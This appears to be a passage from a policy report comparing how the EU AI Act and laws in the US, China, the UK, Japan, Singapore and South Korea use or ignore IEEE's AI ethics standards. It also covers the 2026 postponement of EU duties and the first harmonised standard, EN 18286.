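| Subject in the AI Act | IEEE 7000 (design process) | P7001 (transparency) | P7003 (bias) | IEEE 7010 (well-being) |
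|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk management** | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| **Data** | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | – |
| **Record-keeping** | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| **Information for users** | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | – |
| **Human oversight** | – | 0.38 | 0.19 | – |
| **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity** | – | – | 0.12 | – |
| **Quality management** | – | – | – | 0.12 |

The scores are expert judgements about alignment with one law, so a low score doesn't mean that a standard is bad. The draft transparency standard scored lowest on the Act's transparency article because the two texts use the word differently. In the Act, it mostly refers to instructions for use, such as a system's purpose and limits, while in IEEE's draft it mostly refers to explaining a system's behaviour. The draft scored much higher on record-keeping because of its detailed logging requirements, but it provided less on how a human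 could intervene in a system's operation. Its highest levels of transparency went beyond the Act and sometimes required experimental methods, whereas the Commission wanted methods that were already reliable.

Soler Garrido and colleagues valued IEEE 7000 because it focused on the product and was more prescriptive than ISO and IEC's work on risk. But the standard covered little after the design stage, while the Act requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. It also lacked detail on risks specific to AI, such as those from training data or from models that nobody can interpret.

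Because companies choose their own values under IEEE 7000, a company could conform to the standard and still neglect a risk to fundamental rights that the Act covers. Soler Garrido and colleagues therefore wanted those risks written into the standard and given priority when assessors check conformity.

Compared with existing work, the draft on bias impressed the reviewers most, because ISO and IEC's equivalent specification was much less advanced. The draft covered the whole life of a system, gave practical advice on data, and dealt with complacency, the tendency of human overseers to accept a system's output. Although it was unfinished, the reviewers recommended finding a way to use it in JTC 21's planned standard on trustworthiness.

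The reviewers found a narrower use for IEEE 7010, whose surveys could help providers monitor a system after launch. They also thought the certification criteria could become a basis for checking compliance with the Act.

It is unclear whether JTC 21 took any of this advice. The study was published before the committee had planned its work for the Act, so it does not cover what the committee did next. The projects that Hennessy and Mügge describe suggest that the committee drew on ISO and IEC instead. For example, one of its projects on bias has the same title as an ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias in machine learning, while another is the committee's own standard on managing bias. Experts who knew the IEEE drafts may have brought ideas from them to meetings, but there is no public evidence that JTC 21 adopted an IEEE text or based a standard on one.

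### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The early start was meant to save time, but the committee began work while legislators were still changing the requirements. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

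In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards and have them ready by the end of 2026. A draft that won enough support in its public enquiry could be published without a formal vote, and small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts. These measures save months, but they remove one of the national bodies' chances to reject changes made after the enquiry and leave the final drafting to fewer people.

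By October 2026 only one of the requested standards was finished. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to the Code of Practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### Regulation 2026/1744 moves the dates

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as the lung-scan tool.

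According to the Official Journal and a document from the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament adopted its position on the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. European Parliament Research gives the adoption date as 29 May, probably a slip for 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have applied.

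The preamble gives late standards as one reason for the delay. Common specifications, other guidance and some national enforcement authorities were also late, so missing standards were not the only cause. Still, the law had come to depend so heavily on voluntary standards that legislators thought it unreasonable to enforce it without them.

The Commission originally proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with the duties applying from the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, but the duties will now apply whether or not the standards are ready.

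The postponement will also have effects after 2027. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell that version to private employers for years without complying, while a rival that launches in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. The exemption matters less for software that needs frequent major updates.

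The regulation also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety law together. The maker of the lung-scan tool, for example, could then test and document it once for both the AI Act and medical-device law. But these documents are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet.

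### EN 18286, the first finished standard

The first standard that JTC 21 finished for the Act is EN 18286:2026, a quality management system standard for organisations that provide AI systems. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EN 18286 sets out how to establish and maintain these procedures. The standards on risk management, data and accuracy, which bear more directly on the product, were still unfinished in October 2026, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

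The European Commission asked for a new standard, even though ISO/IEC 42001 already covered the management of AI and would have been quicker to adopt. It did so because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match those of the Act, which is concerned with risks to people rather than to the organisation. JTC 21 members also voted to make ISO/IEC 42001 a European standard, but following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

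The draft of EN 18286 went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, as recorded in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026.

The Commission has since cited the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and says the standard took effect under it on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

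The citation may give providers less protection than it appears to. Under Article 40 of the Act, the presumption covers the requirements for the AI system itself, which the European Commission describes in the revised request as Articles 9 to 15. Quality management is instead a duty of the provider, under Article 17. The 2026 regulation left that part of Article 40 unchanged but added a paragraph that refers to a presumption for both the system requirements and the provider's duties. A regulator is unlikely to reject a standard that the Commission requested, reviewed and cited, but a court could read the Act more strictly.

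EN 18286 took 349 days from public enquiry to citation. If another draft took as long, it would have to enter public enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, when the duties for hiring software begin. Providers also need time to apply a standard.

### How the Commission delegates and keeps control

The delays show how much the Commission depends on organisations it doesn't run. Hennessy and Mügge describe this as a dilemma, because the EU needs the standards bodies' expertise but also wants control over the answers to political questions, such as how much bias is acceptable. They examined more than fifty official documents and interviewed ten people, including policymakers and members of JTC 21. The interviews were off the record, so readers can't check them.

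On one account, the EU has two kinds of relationship with standards bodies. It gave CEN, CENELEC and ETSI their authority to write harmonised standards and could in principle withdraw it. ISO and IEC already had their authority, and the EU merely makes use of it. The Commission therefore has formal powers over the European bodies but must rely mostly on persuasion with the international ones. By this reasoning, its influence over IEEE would be weaker still, since IEEE has no recognition under the regulation that the EU could withdraw.

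The Commission's formal powers are strongest before and after the drafting. It negotiates the content of a request with the standards bodies, sets the deadlines, and can refuse to cite the finished standard. During drafting, it has no formal right to interfere in the text or the committee's decisions, but it has informal means of influence, including the funding it provides to the bodies. Its contribution to ETSI, paid jointly with the European Free Trade Association, fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Hennessy and Mügge found no public explanation for the cut and do not claim that it was a punishment.

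The Commission has been unusually active in the work on AI standards. Members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had commented on drafts that did not fit the Act, though the researchers treat this claim cautiously because few sources support it. One policymaker told them that officials win arguments in these meetings through knowledge rather than political pressure. If so, the Commission needs staff who understand the technical questions almost as well as the company experts do, which weakens one of the main reasons for delegating standard-setting.

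The Commission's strongest power over a standard is to refuse to cite it, but a refusal would also harm the Commission. Providers would have to wait longer for a standard, and the Commission might have to write common specifications without the outside expertise it had hoped to use. After two missed deadlines, a committee might reasonably expect the Commission to accept an imperfect text. For now, the new dates reduce the pressure to accept such a text, but that pressure will return as December 2027 approaches.

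Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavier intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. The system's claim to independence rests on consensus among national bodies, and that claim is weaker if officials have steered the outcome. But the Commission is under pressure to do more, including from the European Ombudsman in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Asking the standards bodies to be more open seems less risky than correcting their drafts, because it leaves the technical decisions with the committee and lets outsiders see who made them.

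## Standards in the United States, China and other countries

The EU names the organisations that can write standards with legal effect. US federal policy instead sets criteria for how an organisation writes its standards, and IEEE meets them.

Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, a federal agency that needs a technical standard must use one from a voluntary consensus body, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard must report why. Circular A-119, the White House budget office's policy on standards, describes a voluntary consensus body as one that is open, balances different interests, follows due process, hears appeals and decides by consensus. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits IEEE as a developer of such standards. Ethically Aligned Design did not go through IEEE's consensus procedure, so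 the policy gives it no preference.

If an agency wanted to require robots in federal hospitals to log their movements, it would have to consider IEEE 7001 before writing its own rules. But the policy applies only after an agency decides it needs a standard, and it doesn't require any agency to regulate AI. NIST listed IEEE's P7000 projects in its 2019 plan for federal work on AI standards, but no federal regulation appears to cite a standard in the 7000 series.

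### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

Although federal policy favors private standards, a government agency, NIST, wrote the best-known American text on managing AI risks, the *AI Risk Management Framework*. Congress told NIST to write it, and NIST published it in January 2023 after public consultation. The framework groups 72 desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

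A company that sells hiring software would first decide who is responsible for the software's risks (govern). It would then work out who uses the software and whom it could harm (map), test it for problems such as bias (measure), and decide which problems to fix first (manage). NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk, so if two companies found the same gap between men's and women's selection rates, one could fix it and the other accept it, and both would still be following the framework.

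CEPA points out that the framework has no official certification comparable to that for ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can say it follows the framework but can't prove it with an official certificate. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* reports a similar complaint about AI standards in general. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, told a 2026 conference that standards describe good practice but "don't tell you how to measure good".

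The framework also depends on the politics of the administration in power, because NIST takes direction from it. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes a shift in US policy from preventing harm to promoting innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for American leadership in global standards and recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A private standards body would have to put such a change to a ballot.

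### Federal work on AI agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on AI agents in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work. The first is to help industry develop standards for agents and to promote American leadership in international standards bodies. The second is to support open-source protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging information, and the third is to support research on agents' security and identity.

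Identity matters because an AI agent acts for someone else. If an agent asks an airline to cancel a ticket, the airline needs to know whose agent it is and whether the passenger authorised the cancellation. Airlines and agent developers would benefit from a shared protocol for checking this, so they have a commercial reason to adopt one, as companies did with Wi-Fi. A protocol could confirm that the passenger authorised the cancellation, but not that cancelling was in the passenger's interest.

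NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* presents this work as a way to help agents operate securely and to cement US "dominance at the technological frontier". The programme relies on "industry-led" standards, so it does not itself impose duties on developers. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) nevertheless advises financial institutions to take part early, because the results could later influence government purchasing and bank supervision. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March 2026 and on a paper about agent identity by 2 April.

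IEEE's P7022 project on generative and agentic AI covers some of the same topics. It is still a draft, so federal agencies cannot yet use it as a consensus standard.

### Colorado removes its defence

States have gone further than the federal government in giving voluntary frameworks legal effect. Colorado's first attempt never took effect.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. A company sued by the state's attorney general had a defence if it had discovered and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together, so following only one of them was not enough. National Law Review notes that the act also used NIST's framework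 to help define a reasonable risk management policy.

A company that held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and followed NIST's framework would probably have had no defence if it learned from a newspaper that its hiring software was rejecting older applicants, because it had not found the problem by one of the listed methods. A company that had found the problem by one of those methods would still have had to prove, without an official certificate, that it complied with NIST's framework.

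The act referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, so if NIST had removed material from it, the conditions for a defence in Colorado would have changed without a vote by the state's legislators.

IEEE's standards could have qualified under the act in two ways. A company could rely on another nationally or internationally recognised framework if it was "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the act's own requirements, and the attorney general could designate further frameworks. No company got the chance to argue that an IEEE standard qualified. IEEE 7003 deals with bias, the act's main concern, but it is not a complete system for managing AI risks, and a company would have had to prove that it was equivalent. IEEE 7000 had the advantage of also being an ISO standard, but it says little about the period after design, when much of the discrimination would occur.

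The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge continued. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, names no standard from NIST, ISO or IEEE. Developers must give their customers information such as intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. An employer must tell applicants before using the technology in a covered decision. It must explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and rejected applicants can ask a person to reconsider, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision and must not simply accept the software's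 output.

According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the new act drops the duties on risk management and impact assessment and replaces the old defence with a chance to correct violations. If the attorney general considers a violation curable, the company gets 60 days to fix it before the state can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This applies whether or not the company followed a framework. The defence in the 2024 act required a framework to be in place before the problem arose, so the change removes a reason to adopt one early.

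A standard can still help with the paperwork, since a company that had prepared a bias profile under IEEE 7003 would already have recorded its software's intended uses, data and limits. The attorney general must also write detailed rules by 1 January 2027 and could refer to standards in them, although the act doesn't require this. Enforcement may be modest, as legislators gave the department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time post.

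The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

### Texas and California

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, provides a defence like the one Colorado abandoned. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risks. The profile applies NIST's general framework to the risks of generative AI. Companies that discover violations in other ways, such as through testing or user feedback, can obtain the defence without following a framework.

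ISO/IEC 42001 would very likely count as a recognised framework. IEEE 7000 is less certain, because it is a design process that includes only some risk management, and the act does not mention it. The defence also has limited value because the act prohibits few things. For example, it bans AI developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a difference in outcomes is not enough to prove that intent. A company whose hiring software unintentionally favours men may therefore not need the defence under this act, though it could still face a claim under other discrimination law.

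California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its fullest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice.

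California does not name the standards developers must use. A developer could include IEEE 7000 in its framework or refer only vaguely to good practice. Once it publishes the framework, it must comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer promised to keep a Value Register under IEEE 7000 and then didn't, California could penalise it, even though IEEE could not. The risk of a penalty also gives a cautious developer a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

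### Proposals to override state laws

A federal statute could override all three state laws. The president cannot override them by executive order, although a December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. California's SB 53 fits that description well. Colorado's act mostly covers how companies use software to make decisions, so it would be more likely to survive. Kelley's (2026) *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that the draft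 would also put existing federal AI programmes into law.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care would give courts more opportunities to use standards as evidence.

Congress had stalled on AI legislation that month, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a "federal standard" is possible. Here the phrase means a binding national law, not a document from a standards body.

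### China's mandatory and recommended standards

In China, the state directs the main standards bodies. The Standardization Administration of China oversees national standards and the technical committees that draft them. Companies, universities and research institutes do much of the drafting, but officials decide which projects go ahead. The most important committee for AI safety is TC260, which deals with cybersecurity and works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

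Chinese national standards are either mandatory or recommended. Companies must comply with mandatory standards, which have the prefix GB and would count as technical regulations under world trade law. They can choose whether to use recommended standards, which have the prefix GB/T. However, the Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they apply, and their products must then meet those standards. California similarly holds developers to the frameworks they publish.

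China's mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. It accompanies a regulation from the Cyberspace Administration and three other government bodies. The regulation sets out who must label content, and the standard gives the technical details.

Providers must give AI-generated content an explicit label, which people can see or hear, and an implicit label in the file's metadata, which identifies the content as AI-generated and names the company that produced it. The height of the text in an image's explicit label must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the image's shortest side. For audio, providers can use a spoken notice or the letters "AI" in Morse code.

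Online platforms then look for the metadata in files that users upload. If the metadata identifies an image as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If there is no label but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must mark the image as suspected AI content. An assessor can check most of this by measuring the visible label and reading the file's metadata. Requirements in the IEEE 7000 series can rarely be checked so directly. But someone who wants to deceive viewers can crop out the visible label and delete the metadata, and the platform must then rely on detection software that makes mistakes.

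GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard on the security of generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025. It was developed from a technical document that TC260 issued in 2024. Providers following that document had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draw a sample of at least 1,000 and obtain acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of the sample. Their services also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions they should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set they should.

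NIST and IEEE mostly avoid numerical thresholds like these. They make an assessment easier to repeat, but they don't show whether the standard measures the right things. The 31 risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy, and content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", so a chatbot could score lower on safety for accurately criticising the government.

The standard is only recommended, but companies are under pressure to follow it because of the registration rules. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company has to submit a security assessment to the authorities and register the service. Providers have used TC260's requirements for that assessment, and a company that ignored them would have to persuade officials that some other method was as good.

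Chinese companies work with IEEE. WeBank, an online bank, led the group that wrote IEEE 3652.1, a guide to federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Federated learning is a technical subject on which companies need a common method. No Chinese law or national AI standard appears to rely on EAD or the IEEE 7000 series.

### The United Kingdom's assurance market

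Britain has no general AI law and leaves AI to existing regulators. The data protection regulator deals with hiring software that misuses applicants' data, for example, and an applicant who suffers discrimination can bring a claim under equality law. Standards from the British Standards Institution (BSI), ISO and IEC remain voluntary.

The government has tried to encourage a market in AI assurance, meaning services that test or audit AI systems and report the results. It counted 524 companies offering such services in 2024, with about 12,500 employees. An employer choosing between two hiring products could ask each vendor for an independent bias audit. If enough employers did this, vendors would pay for audits even if the law didn't require them.

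Some companies already see a benefit from standards. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given it "structure" for managing risk and protecting data. This customer's opinion does not show that its product became safer. The assurance market also works only if buyers can tell a good audit from a bad one. In a plan published in September 2025, the UK government judged it too early to accredit AI assurance companies, partly because the standards they would use were still immature. It preferred to start with a professional certification scheme for the people who do the work. IEEE already sells a certificate for individuals, but the plan did not give it official standing.

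IEEE's standards appear in the catalogue of the AI Standards Hub, a government-backed project that helps organisations find and understand AI standards. A listing helps a company discover IEEE 7001 but gives the company no legal reason to use it. According to White, BSI's policy director, David Bell, told the Hub's 2026 summit that AI was testing the standards system "like nothing else ever has".

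Ministers seem unlikely to make many of these standards compulsory, so the pressure to follow most of them comes mainly from customers. According to Yoo, the Treasury has criticised regulators for relying on rules that protect them from blame but leave little room for judgment. In October 2025 the government proposed "sandboxes", in which companies could test AI products under temporarily relaxed regulations.

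### Japan's voluntary guidelines

Japan's AI law, the AI Promotion Act, took full effect in September 2025, and its purpose is to promote the technology. Companies are asked to cooperate with government policy, but the act has no fines for those that don't. The government can investigate when AI harms people's rights and give guidance and advice to the companies involved.

Most of the practical detail is in the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two Japanese ministries first published in April 2024. The guidelines set out ten common principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability, and divide the work of applying them among companies that develop AI, provide it as a service or use it in their business. For example, the developer of hiring software would check its training data for bias, while the employer would make sure staff understood the software's limits. The guidelines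 are not legally binding.

Guidelines under the act still have a firmer legal basis than EAD, because the act directs the government to produce them in line with international norms. Officials could use ISO or IEEE standards to do this, but the act names neither organisation. IEEE consulted people in Japan through the 2017 workshop while writing EAD. No official use of the IEEE 7000 series under the act was found.

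The government can also publicise bad conduct or use other laws, such as those on personal data and consumer protection. The promotional law gives officials a way to learn about problems but few ways to make companies fix them.

### Singapore's testing toolkit

Singapore's government also relies on voluntary measures, but it supplies software as well as guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the AI Verify toolkit in 2022. A company can run the toolkit on its own computers without giving the government its model or data.

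AI Verify covers eleven principles. The software tests the model for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other principles, such as accountability and human oversight, the company mainly answers questions about its procedures and supplies documents as evidence. The company can show the resulting report to customers.

For hiring software, the AI Verify toolkit could compare results for men and women, including error rates, but the company would still have to choose the measure and decide how large a difference is acceptable. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority says that AI Verify does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is free from bias. The company also runs the tests itself, so a customer has to trust that it used suitable data and reported all the results.

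Even so, a common tool removes some of the freedom that process standards allow. Companies following IEEE 7003 could write incompatible tests, but those that choose the same measure in a common tool will calculate it the same way. Singapore's original toolkit was better suited to models that sort or score people than to chatbots, and in 2024 the country released a separate tool for testing large language models. In January 2026 it added guidance on AI agents, which also has no legal force.

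IEEE appears to have no formal role in AI Verify. The toolkit could nevertheless produce evidence for a bias profile under IEEE 7003.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes some duties but keeps certification voluntary. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, lending and healthcare. Companies that provide high-impact AI must also manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of what they have done.

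The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act. It can order a company to correct a violation, and fines go up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is trivial for a large company, so an order to change a product and the resulting publicity probably matter more.

The act asks companies that offer high-impact AI to try to obtain certification of its safety and reliability beforehand, and it requires government bodies that buy such systems to give certified products priority. A vendor of hiring software could therefore sell to private employers without a certificate but might be at a disadvantage in a public tender. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, already runs a certification scheme for trustworthy AI.

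LG's IEEE certificate for ThinQ ON may not help here, because a home hub is not an obvious example of high-impact AI and the act does not name IEEE's programme. South Korea also supports the international bodies in which it has a national vote. The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards, the country's member body at ISO, paid for ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance*, which encourages regulators to use international standards for technical detail. That advice would favour ISO/IEC 42001 and the ISO edition of IEEE 7000 over the rest of the 7000 series.

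The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Body that writes the standard or framework | Legal effect | Enforcer | Role of IEEE's AI ethics standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** (federal) | Private standards bodies; NIST for its framework | Voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires them | The agency that issues the regulation or contract | Eligible for federal use; no regulation found that cites them |
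| **Colorado** (from January 2027) | None named | No credit for following a framework | Attorney general | None |
| **Texas** | NIST, or the body behind another recognised framework | Can form part of a defence | Attorney general | Not named; could be argued to qualify |
| **California** | The developer chooses | Large developers must describe their use of standards and follow their published frameworks | Attorney general | Not named; a developer could choose them |
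| **China** | Technical committees under state direction | GB standards bind; GB/T standards are voluntary, though regulators may expect their use | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | None found |
| **United Kingdom** | BSI, ISO and IEC | Voluntary | Existing regulators, under their own laws | Catalogued by the AI Standards Hub; no legal role found |
| **Japan** | Government ministries, for the business guidelines | Voluntary | Nobody; the government can investigate and advise | None found |
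| **Singapore** | Infocomm Media Development Authority, for AI Verify | Voluntary | Nobody | None found |
| **South Korea** | Korean standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Certification is voluntary, with priority in public purchasing; the AI Basic Act itself binds | Ministry of Science and ICT | None found in the act |

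## Why the same standard is applied differently from country to country

ISO and IEC changed only the cover and foreword of IEEE 7000 when they adopted it, so the standard has the same text everywhere. A company that follows it can still end up with a different product and legal position in each country where it sells.

IEEE wanted some of this variation between countries. Ethically Aligned Design (EAD) calls for a method of turning legal obligations into technical decisions, one that would "allow for diverse cultural norms as well as differing legal and regulatory frameworks". It also advises designers to start by identifying the norms of the community in which people will use the system. EAD's human rights principle limits this variation because it applies to every system in every country.

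### Causes of variation

The legal value of a standard depends partly on whether national law recognises the body that issued it. US federal policy accepts IEEE because of its procedures, while the EU has a closed list of recognised bodies that does not include IEEE.

Buyers' preferences also matter. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, suggests that a certificate could help a company in Europe but count for little in East Asia. This illustration has no data behind it, and LG's publicity for its IEEE mark suggests that at least one large Korean company thinks the mark is worth having.

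A standard is also more likely to be applied differently when it leaves more to the user's judgement. IEEE 7000 lets each company rank the values its product affects, and encourages companies to ask a question based on local ethical traditions. A company that makes software for ranking CVs could rank these values differently in two countries if job seekers in one worry most about discrimination and those in the other about who will see their data. IEEE 7001's requirement for a time-stamped log leaves much less room for such differences.

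Discretion alone explains differences between companies better than differences between countries. Two companies in the same city could rank their values in opposite orders. A national pattern appears only if companies in one country tend to make the same choices, perhaps because they are subject to the same laws and hire the same consultants.

National standards bodies can also change an international standard when they adopt it. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) describes a Mexican draft standard for glazed pottery that drew on ISO's but set stricter limits on lead and cadmium. Mexico wanted more protection for health, and the EU feared that Mexico would stop accepting tests carried out under the ISO standard. This cause of variation matters little for IEEE 7000, because no national edition appears to alter its text, and the text has few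 numerical limits that a country could tighten.

Courts and regulators can interpret and enforce the same wording differently. If the EU cites a harmonised standard, the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it for all member states. An American court could interpret the same clause differently if it appeared in a contract, and no international court would resolve the difference. Enforcement also depends on resources. Colorado's legislators funded less than half a full-time post to enforce the state's new AI act, so an official is less likely to read a company's records closely there.

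### One hiring tool in four places

Suppose that in January 2028 the company sells the same CV-ranking software to employers in the EU, Colorado, China and Singapore. It designed the software under IEEE 7000 and keeps a complete Value Register. The EU's duties for hiring software and Colorado's act should both apply by then.

| | What following IEEE 7000 earns | What the company or its customers must do besides |
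|---|---|---|
| **EU** | No presumption of conformity, but the register can serve as evidence | The company must show that the software meets the AI Act's requirements, run a quality management system, assess its own conformity and enter the software in an EU database |
| **Colorado** | No defence, but the register contains some of the information customers need | The company must tell employers about intended uses, training data and limitations; employers must notify applicants, explain rejections and offer human review where reasonable |
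| **China** | No formal credit, but the register can support a privacy impact assessment | Under data protection law, employers must assess the impact of automated decisions, explain those with significant effects and let applicants refuse purely automated ones |
| **Singapore** | No formal credit, but the register can supply evidence for an AI Verify report | The company has no duties specific to AI; general laws on data protection and fair hiring apply |

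Following IEEE 7000 gives the company no formal legal advantage in any of the four jurisdictions, but it produces records the company can reuse. These records are more useful in some jurisdictions than in others. Colorado requires software descriptions, which the company has probably already written. The EU also requires evidence on accuracy and logging, which IEEE 7000 does not cover. A company that had spent a year on its Value Register would still have to do much of its European testing.

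Local law can also change the product. Suppose a customer asks for a setting that hides job applicants over 35. EU law allows employers to set age limits only if they can justify them. US law protects workers aged 40 and over, all of whom the setting would exclude. Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act, due to take effect by the end of 2027, will ban age discrimination by employers with at least 25 staff. China's Employment Promotion Law does not list age as a prohibited ground for discrimination, and job adverts there often set a limit of 35.

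IEEE 7000 does not settle whether the company should offer the setting in China. The company could put equality first and leave the setting out everywhere, or it could consult mainly Chinese employers, give more weight to their freedom to choose staff, and include it in China. It could probably claim conformity either way, although older applicants would have a good argument that the setting does unnecessary harm. Much depends on whether the company consults any of them.

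### Whether standards cause the differences

Legislators created most of the differences in this example, and IEEE 7000 does not remove them. Without the standard, Colorado would still require explanations, and Singapore would still have no AI law.

The age setting is a partial exception. If a standard banned age filters, every company that followed it would leave them out in all four places. IEEE 7000 lets a company do only what each country's law requires, so the product differs where the laws differ.

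Precise standards don't guarantee uniformity either. The Wi-Fi standard leaves engineers little discretion, but China required smartphones with Wi-Fi to also support WAPI, a Chinese alternative. According to Wijkström and McDaniels, the United States and the EU objected, and China replied that the international standard alone was not secure enough.

Standards bodies also create some variation by competing with each other. Schiff, who also worked on IEEE 7010, analysed 517 entries in the database of Britain's AI Standards Hub, some of them versions of the same standard. ISO/IEC, IEEE and ITU each had more than 50. Even within the IEEE 7000 series, several standards cover similar ground, and IEEE offers no tool for choosing between them. Two companies with the same aim could therefore pick different IEEE standards and produce records that a customer can't easily compare. ICC says some participants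 also use standards projects to promote their own policies or trade interests.

The split between ISO/IEC 42001 and the European EN 18286 arose because the international standard did not fit the AI Act, even though the split looks like another case of competition. Law and politics seem to explain most of the variation in these cases, and flexible or overlapping standards add to it. Comparing companies that follow the same standard under different laws would provide better evidence, but no such study of IEEE 7000 appears to exist.

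### Shared records and local tests

The main argument that standards reduce variation is that they let companies do some of the work once. ICC argues that standards often provide a common approach even where laws differ, and that governments can avoid costly national requirements by citing standards. Suppose each of the four markets requires a file that takes 500 hours to prepare, including 300 hours spent on facts that are the same everywhere, such as how the software works. Preparing four separate files would take 2,000 hours. Recording the shared facts once would reduce the total to 300 + 4 × 200 = 1,100 hours.

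That saving requires only a willingness to accept the shared record, without any change to national law. ICC represents businesses, which would benefit from lower costs, but small companies that could not otherwise afford to sell abroad would benefit too.

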